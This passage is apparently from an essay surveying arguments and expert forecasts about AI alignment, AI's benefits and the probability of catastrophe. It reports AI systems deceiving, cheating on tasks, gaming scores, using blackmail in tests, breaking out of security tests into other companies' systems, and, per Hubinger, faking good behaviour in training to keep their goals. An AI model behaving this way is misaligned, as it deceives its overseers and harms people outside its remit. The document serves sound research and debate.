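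Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made an early case for optimism in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They pointed out that developers can inspect and change every number inside an AI system, repeat the same test as often as they like, and train the system directly on the behaviour they want. Parents can do none of this to a child's brain, yet most children grow up with decent values. Belrose and Pope put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. Their comparison doesn't address MIRI's complaint that developers can see all the numbers without knowing what they mean. Children also share a long evolutionary history with their parents, while AI systems share no such history with humans.

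Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on AI safety at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, draws on newer evidence in *Alignment will happen by default* (2025). He argues that if the classic fears were right, harder training should have given AI systems stranger goals, but each generation has followed its developers' intentions better than the last. He cites an experiment by Apollo Research in which a model working as a share trader was under pressure to make money and had an illegal tip. The model almost never traded illegally when its instructions strongly discouraged it, but almost always did when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to please its managers. In another experiment, Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity, and the rate of lies fell from 25% to 5%.

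Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought". Garriga-Alonso's most interesting argument is that nobody has seen today's models planning to take over the world, and that they are too weak to hide such plans. He is replying to sceptics who say that these models don't try to take over because they are too weak to succeed.

Readers objected that models are less honest than Garriga-Alonso claims. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document, and it invented some that looked exactly like what he wanted. Others called this an ordinary error rather than a lie. Another reader cited Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks, even when told to report the problem instead. Garriga-Alonso later called a side remark in the post naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post". Redwood Research's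 *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, similarly describes AI systems that aim to look successful and barely try on tasks whose results are hard to check. This behavior is a serious fault in machines that are supposed to do work people can't check, though it is not a plot against humanity.

### Why Hubinger is still worried

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that developers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problem. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was right, so they can tell whether a correction worked. They will lose that check when systems do things nobody can follow.

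In early 2024, Hubinger named three ways training might produce dangerous goals and estimated the probability that each would be a catastrophic problem. His post reviews them almost two years later.

| Possible source of dangerous goals | Probability (2024) | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Further training that brings out a harmful character | 10–15% | Seen only in forms that are easy to detect |
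| Long training on tasks such as running a company | 20–25% | Still the most worrying, and hardly tested |

The third danger could arise if a developer trains a system to run a business over several years, because the training rewards systems that pursue money, influence and their own continued operation. A system with long-term goals of its own also has a reason to behave well during training, since bad behaviour would lead the developer to change those goals. If it behaves perfectly for that reason, the training has nothing to correct, and the system's goals could be almost anything.

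Garriga-Alonso replied that people can fail at alignment many times and still be fine. New models are expensive and improve in small steps, so he thinks no single one will gain a decisive lead. This contradicts Soares's claim that people get only one try. Garriga-Alonso added that Anthropic's present efforts were working and that everyone else should move on to other problems. Hubinger agreed that present efforts were working but expected alignment to become much harder. The two agree on nearly all the evidence about current models, but disagree about whether success with systems that people can check is good evidence about systems that they can't.

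Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, takes a position between them in *Alignment is not solved*. After several models from early 2025 cheated, lied or resorted to blackmail in tests, he was nervous enough to write an internal memo. A fairly small amount of extra training then nearly eliminated some of the worst behaviour. He concedes that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still understand the models' outputs. But he thinks people only need an AI that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research, because it can then work out how to align a superintelligence.

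One reader of Leike's post pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and no independent group will catch them. According to Transformer, Russell thinks safe AI is possible but companies won't build it without regulation, because they would need to make their systems millions of times safer.

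Events in 2026 tested the second step of the chain, the early discovery of faults. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, and reports that the biased reasoning it found is less common in its newer models. People found the fault and began to correct it, but only after it had done some harm, which is tolerable while the harm is small.

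### AI systems as alignment researchers

Leike's plan requires AI systems that can do alignment research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, Claude looked for ways to let weak models supervise the training of stronger ones. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave it a broader task. They asked whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten known faults in other models:

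| Fault | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful actions for a needless advantage |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it has the information to know is false |
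| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their group |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the published research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one powerful chip, and shared the results. The models they trained were small, with 2 to 7 billion adjustable numbers. A separate program scored every attempt on three to five tests and combined the scores using a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 10% on another, its ordinary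 average is 50% but its geometric mean is 30%. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further test secret for each fault.

The best AI methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also improved results on all ten secret tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea for each of those seven. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

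The comparison with humans is less fair than it sounds, because the agents could test an idea, look at the result and try again, and the humans could not. The AI figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which scored well by luck. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues present the result as a reason to divide the work, with AI systems finding promising methods and people then refining them.

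The methods may also have weakened the models in other ways. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss drops of around ten percentage points. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

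In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 had about sixty hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet's work closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This experiment is the closest the study comes to Leike's plan, in which each model helps to align a stronger one. But another Claude model carried out the audits and judged the results, so a blind spot that the models share could have gone unnoticed.

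The study is good evidence that AI can speed up the correction of faults that people already know how to measure. It is much weaker evidence about Hubinger's main worry, because he expects the danger to come from long training on other tasks, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive that. They also warn that nobody has tests for faults that are new or very rare, and that alignment may improve more slowly than ability because its harder failures take longer to observe.

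### How a century of medicine might fit into ten years

The next step in the argument is that safe systems would bring large gains. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes these gains in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks, with millions of copies running at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it would achieve in its first five to ten years.

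He rejects the idea that it would transform everything within days, because several things would hold it up:

- Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, so experiments take time.
- Some questions need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and respect for people's rights limit what anyone may do.
- The laws of physics allow no exceptions.

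Over time, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster laboratory methods.

Amodei bases his estimate for biology on the claim that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. Five to ten years would then bring 50 to 100 discoveries, which would take people 50 to 100 years at the present rate. As evidence, he notes that the same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He also thinks many discoveries come later than they could have. Biologists knew about the natural CRISPR system in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool.

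Amodei doubts that a hundred years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments must follow others. If a treatment needs eight experiments in a row, and each takes six months, it will take four years however many geniuses work on it. A hundred such projects can run at once, so there can be many more treatments, but each will still take about four years. He expects clinical trials to be less of an obstacle than people think. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, and small effects take large studies to detect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which worked well, in nine months.

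From this Amodei predicts the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, and perhaps a human lifespan of 150 years. Some of these predictions go beyond the trends he relies on. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, and at that rate they would fall by 87% in a century. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but largely because fewer children died, and that offers little guidance on how to slow ageing. He admits that slowing ageing would require different methods, and that nobody could be sure within ten years that lifespans had doubled.

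The weakest part of the estimate is the factor of ten. Discoveries that could have come earlier are easy to spot afterwards, but we can't tell from them how many more remain. The falling returns on drug research that Thorstad describes suggest that the easy ones may be running out. Better researchers might reverse that decline, but nobody has tested this on the scale Amodei has in mind. Even a threefold acceleration would bring 15 to 30 years of medical progress in five to ten, which would be a very large benefit.

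### Who would control the gains, and who would get them

Amodei is much less confident about politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy or peace, and he notes that it would make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He wants a coalition of democracies to gain a lead in AI and share the benefits with countries that join it. This plan could provoke a race that makes developers careless, so it may strengthen the third step of the chain but weaken the first two.

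Successful alignment doesn't prevent a seizure of power, and could make one easier. A ruler with machines that reliably obey their owner wouldn't have to rely on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Leike notes that it is easy to improve a model's behaviour, but that it would also be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

Amodei hopes that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Eradication campaigns have worked before, as with smallpox. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. In sub-Saharan Africa, ten years of that growth would raise income per person from about $2,000 to about $12,400. At around 10% a year, the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the late twentieth century, it would reach about $5,200. He says growth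 of 20% would not happen by default.

Amodei also expects AI eventually to become so cheap and capable that most people can no longer earn a living by working. He mentions a universal basic income but suspects it would be only a small part of the answer. Kulveit and colleagues fear the same loss of economic importance. Amodei treats it as a problem for societies to solve, but they doubt that people without economic power could make anyone solve it.

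### Life without need

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects people to adapt. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he claims that "the takeoff has started" and is less strange than one might expect. He predicts that systems able to discover new insights will arrive in 2026, and robots able to do useful physical work in 2027. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* explains that the forecast rests on several simultaneous feedback loops, in which AI speeds up research, research produces better AI and robots, and these build the equipment for still more AI. Altman calls the process gentle because people get used to each advance before the next one arrives. He thinks that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

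Altman doesn't claim this will happen by itself. He wants developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country controls too much of it. But naming these tasks doesn't show that anyone can do them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman's essay reassures readers even though things would clearly go badly by default. Fortune (2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman was thinking, for the first time in more than a decade, about what comes after superintelligence.

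In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks whether life would still have a purpose if everything went right. He distinguishes two ways people could become unnecessary. In the milder one, machines do all the paid work, and people fill their time with hobbies, sport, study and raising children. In the deeper one, even these activities lose their practical point. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept the body fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into the brain, and a robot might be a better parent than a human.

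He finds several things that would still give life value. People could feel great pleasure and have rich experiences of beauty or understanding. They could do things for their own sake, or set themselves goals that only their own effort can satisfy, as a climber does by refusing to take a helicopter to the summit. They could also keep up traditions and honour promises, which a machine can't always do on their behalf. For example, a parent may care that a birthday card comes from their own child, even if a machine could draw a better one.

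Rudolf and Florence look for clues in groups that already live with little material need, such as the Victorian upper class and successful founders in San Francisco. Many took up art, science or charity, though some competed fiercely for status. Rudolf and Florence accept that hardship can give life meaning and that a good future would be shallower in that sense, but they think the loss is worth accepting. Amodei adds that most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. This suggests that an easy life could be good, but the groups were small and privileged, and their members could still earn money, hold office or change the world around them. If machines decided everything, people might miss that influence more than they missed work.

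### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the choice between utopia and catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They call AI "normal" because they think people and institutions will shape its effects and can keep control of it without drastic measures, not because they think it is unimportant.

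Their argument depends on separating the stages a technology passes through. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations change how they work. Even very fast progress at the first stage may not speed up the last. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers, not just replace a steam engine with an electric motor. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. A widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a study at a hospital.

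Amodei allows for similar delays but expects very capable AI to find ways around them. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the missing knowledge comes only from using a system in the real world, at a pace people can tolerate. They predict that large economic effects will take decades and that people's work will increasingly consist of directing and supervising AI. They also doubt that greater intelligence automatically brings power, since power depends on what people allow a system to do and on the tools others have. They would rather make society better at withstanding accidents and attacks than concentrate AI in a few supposedly safe hands.

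By October 2026, about eighteen months later, it was too early to judge a forecast about decades. Adoption has been fastest in software. Leike reports that people at Anthropic wrote most of their research code by hand at the start of 2025, and that Claude was writing almost all of it by the end of the year. This is much faster than the spread of electricity, but an AI company is the easiest place to adopt AI, since the staff know the tools and can usually undo a mistake. Leike's account also fits the prediction about work, because his researchers now direct and check a good deal of work they used to do themselves.

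The prediction that ordinary precautions will keep AI under control has fared worse. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's own audits had missed comparable faults. People noticed both problems and responded, as they do after accidents with other technologies. But while slow adoption limits the harm from systems that customers have to install, an AI that breaks into other computers can cause harm without being adopted. The comparison with electricity is therefore better evidence about how quickly the benefits will arrive than about how bad an accident could be.

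Medicine would test the two forecasts more clearly. If AI becomes as capable as Amodei describes, his forecast implies that the number of effective new treatments reaching patients should rise several times over within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most of the new ideas to be held up throughout that decade by trials, approval and the time hospitals need to learn how to use them.

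## What researchers and forecasters expect

Most AI researchers and forecasters surveyed expect AI to do more good than harm, but many of them also see a real chance of catastrophe. Their typical estimates of that chance range from less than 0.1% to 25%. Much of this range comes from differences in what counts as a catastrophe, how soon it has to happen and who answers the question.

### The risks an expert panel sees

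The most detailed recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The panel and a sample of the public answer a new set of questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth set, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

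Panel members estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths. They considered two scenarios. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. If progress is rapid, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

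The median expert thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe five times as likely this century and about twelve times as likely by 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this is because fast progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a tenth of humanity had died, much as Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about the value of warnings.

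The 2% and the 10% each assume a particular speed of progress, so neither is an overall estimate. Someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance and slow progress the other 90% would arrive at

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

Someone who thinks the two equally likely would get 6%. Most experts on the panel are probably nearer the first figure, judging by their answers about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median forecasts for when this happens, if it does, were a 25% chance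 by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% and 40%. The rapid scenario is harder to meet because it also requires physical skills, and requires them by 2030.

The panel may be too cautious about speed. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR, which runs this test, published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed. This is only one test of one kind of work, but if the experts underestimate progress elsewhere too, the 10% deserves more weight than they give it.

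Panel members think smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. They most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. People could recover from most of these harms, although an authoritarian government with advanced AI might be very hard to remove.

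### The gains the panel expects

A month later, the same panel forecast AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects Americans' life expectancy, now 79 years, to reach 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median forecast for 2050 is 1.65 million deaths if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many panel members doubted that new treatments would make the main difference in the near term, because these diseases kill largely where people are poor and lack adequate health care.

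Rapid progress would also raise economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year in 2050, from 2% in recent decades. An economy doubles in 14 years at 5% growth, compared with 35 years at 2%. For developing countries, the median expert expects growth of close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025 and nearly 6% in the 2000s. Some panel members feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, closing the usual route out of poverty. Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20% growth in developing economies is far above the median forecast, though the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that these economies will grow by at least 11% in 2050.

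The panel expects little change in happiness. When pollsters ask people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the average is 5.44, and it has hardly moved in over a decade. Most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 are about 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the speed of AI progress. Panel members noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic moved the average much. Some added that only a few people might share in the new wealth, and that AI could leave many without a sense of purpose.

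The median expert's forecast of AI's benefits is much closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view than to Amodei's. Amodei imagines lifespans of perhaps 150 years, while the panel expects a life expectancy of 95 in 2100, seventy years after AI has caught up with the best humans at everything. But a median forecast describes only the middle of what someone expects, so an expert can predict a life expectancy of 95 and still give a 10% chance to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

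The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what overall effect AI will have on the United States over the next twenty years. It found that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expect a somewhat or very positive effect. Nearly three-quarters of the experts think AI will make people better at solving problems, but more than two-thirds think it will make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

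Few of these people expect AI to have little effect. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 its effect will be comparable to that of electricity, and another 35% that it will be comparable to that of agriculture or even the rise of humans. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison to electricity is therefore common among experts, but on average experts considered a larger effect just as likely.

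### Surveys of AI researchers

An older kind of survey asks people to imagine human-level AI exists and to divide 100% among five possible results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used this method in 2012 and 2013, and the experts who answered gave the two bad results a combined chance of about one in three. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run a larger series of surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

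In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The question about outcomes assumed "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these "net optimists" gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the "net pessimists", who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

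These two findings are compatible. A researcher might give a 30% chance to an extremely good outcome, 35% to a good one, 15% to a neutral one, 12% to a bad one and 8% to an extremely bad one. Good outcomes add up to 65% and bad ones to 20%, so this person is an optimist who also sees an 8% chance of something like extinction. About a third of all respondents (48% of 68%) were optimists of roughly this kind. Knowing whether someone is an optimist or a pessimist therefore tells us little about how dangerous they think AI is. An optimist who gives the worst outcome 8% and a pessimist who gives it 12% may have views closer to each other's than to those of others in their own group.

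Respondents separately estimated how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to what most people in the field mean by an existential catastrophe. The median answer in 2023 was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts carried out the fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

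The median doubled, but opinion shifted much less. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. Portfolio adds that, across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%. The mean, which does not jump in this way, rose by only about an eighth.

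The same researchers disagreed about the best pace for AI development. In 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly, and 29% if it kept its present pace. Some other risks worried more of them than extinction did. False information such as deepfakes caused substantial or extreme concern for 83% of them, compared with 46% for very powerful AI with badly set goals. A person can worry more about deepfakes because they are nearly certain and still believe that extinction would be incomparably worse.

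Most of them also did not expect an intelligence explosion soon after human-level AI. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Most researchers thus expect slower progress than Soares does, which should give people more time to notice problems.

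A smaller and more recent survey suggests that opinion is still divided. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a fairly good or very good long-term effect on humanity, while 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect and 9.7% an extremely negative one. But 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half of the researchers want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

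### People who work on the risk, and people who don't

The highest typical estimates come from people who work on the risk. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, all invited to the same meeting, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, although most of these people see AI as the main one. Respondents also interpreted the terms differently. One put extinction below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but that it might not make the future bad.

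Severin Field, who published a survey of 111 AI experts in 2025, found that they fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent that might escape control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worried, or equally that people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it.

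Researchers from the same region can also disagree widely on the same question. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI causes extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others called it low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought that nobody knows enough to give a figure. Averages leave out people who give no figure, so published averages make experts look more willing to put a number on the risk than they are.

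Members of the public seem more alarmed than most researchers, at least when they can answer in words rather than numbers. The pollster Public First surveyed about 2,100 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% saw a moderate risk, for a total of 63%. In the same poll, 48% supported pausing the development of advanced AI and 31% supported continuing it.

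Public First put the same questions to people in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that across the six countries, 55% to 65% of people, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* adds that most people in several of the countries would accept falling behind in AI for a safer approach. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same month that found Americans hopeful about scientific advances, worried about jobs, and more inclined to slow AI down than to stop it.

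Public First began its poll the day after Amodei called for slower development, when the dangers of AI were getting heavy news coverage, so some of the alarm may fade. The answers are also hard to compare with probabilities. A "moderate" risk of human extinction might mean 30% to one person and 2% to another, since 2% is a lot for extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its public sample for numbers, the median probability given for an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 35%, compared with 62% among experts.

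### Why the figures differ

The table puts the main questions about bad outcomes side by side.

| Who answered, and when | What counted as the bad outcome | Deadline or condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, May–June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | By 2100, with slow or rapid progress to 2030 | Median 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
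| The same experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By the end of 2050 | Median 62% |
| AI researchers, October 2023, AI Impacts | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024, AI Impacts, in Portfolio | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Leaders in AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
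| Nordic researchers, 2026, in Omni | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, from AI | Before 2050 | From low to 60–80% |
| American adults, September 2026, in Kommersant | AI destroys humanity | None | 63% see at least a moderate risk |

Definitions matter most in interpreting these estimates. The panel's 10% cannot serve as a p(doom) because it includes events that kill a tenth of humanity, even if the survivors recover, and excludes the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which humans permanently lose control of their future without a single death. The AI Impacts question has the better definition, but the answers also depend on how likely each researcher thinks AGI is.

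A forecast of "catastrophe" means little without a definition of the word. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), catastrophic outcomes include losses above $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina. The 272 experts surveyed rated 24 risks from AI over several rounds in late 2025, and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. These chances are far higher than the 0.08% to 1% that the median panel expert gives for the same year, but they cover outcomes that would not threaten civilisation. For example, Americans reported nearly $21 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025 alone, so losses from AI-assisted fraud could pass $100 billion worldwide.

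Forecasts of when AGI will come depend just as much on how it is defined. The Cybernews survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not built for, and 22.3% of researchers said it already exists. Under the panel's much stricter definition, the median date is 2050. We can learn almost nothing from these answers about whether the two groups disagree.

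Small changes in wording can shift survey answers by decades. In 2023, the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 for every *occupation*. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are so far apart. They also found that people who named a year for a given probability expected machines to master every task in 17 years, compared with 34 years for people who gave a probability for a given year. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance varied from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording.

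Reporting the mean instead of the median can triple a figure. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as in the 2023 survey. The person who said 65% accounts for four-fifths of that mean. The survey's actual answers were about as uneven. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher believes. But someone who thinks each of the five people is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the most worried person is right adds 13 percentage points to the risk. However, a few careless or exaggerated answers can raise the mean a lot.

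Finally, the results depend on who chooses to reply. AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people replied. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano supposed that worried researchers might be three times as likely to reply as others, in which case 40% of the answers could represent only about 20% of the field. The same reasoning applies to the 51% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment in 2024. If 21% of worried researchers replied and 7% of the rest did, the true share would be about 26%, and the overall response rate would still be about one in ten. If worried researchers were instead one-third as likely to reply as others, the true share would be 76%.

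Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that the 2023 survey may have leaned towards alarm. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates, and Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. The check is reassuring about groups that pollsters can identify in advance, but worried researchers are not such a group. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at academic conferences. These researchers know the newest systems best but have careers and money at stake, so including too few of them could bias the result in either direction.

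The effect is easiest to see where organisers choose the respondents. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading AI companies and had released 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* appeared. One interviewee put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and another at no less than 10%. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The same caution applies to the 59 leaders in AI safety, because people who think the danger is small seldom make a career of working on it. Their knowledge of the arguments is a reason to listen to them, but they agree that the danger is serious partly because of who joins the field.

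Panels of ordinary people have the same difficulty. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of AI experts. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost the same figure for experts, 57.5%, but its figure for the public was 42%, more than twice Pew's. Nothing else suggests that Americans became that much more positive about AI in between. People willing to answer long forecasting questionnaires are probably more interested in technology than the general public, and the answer options may also have differed.

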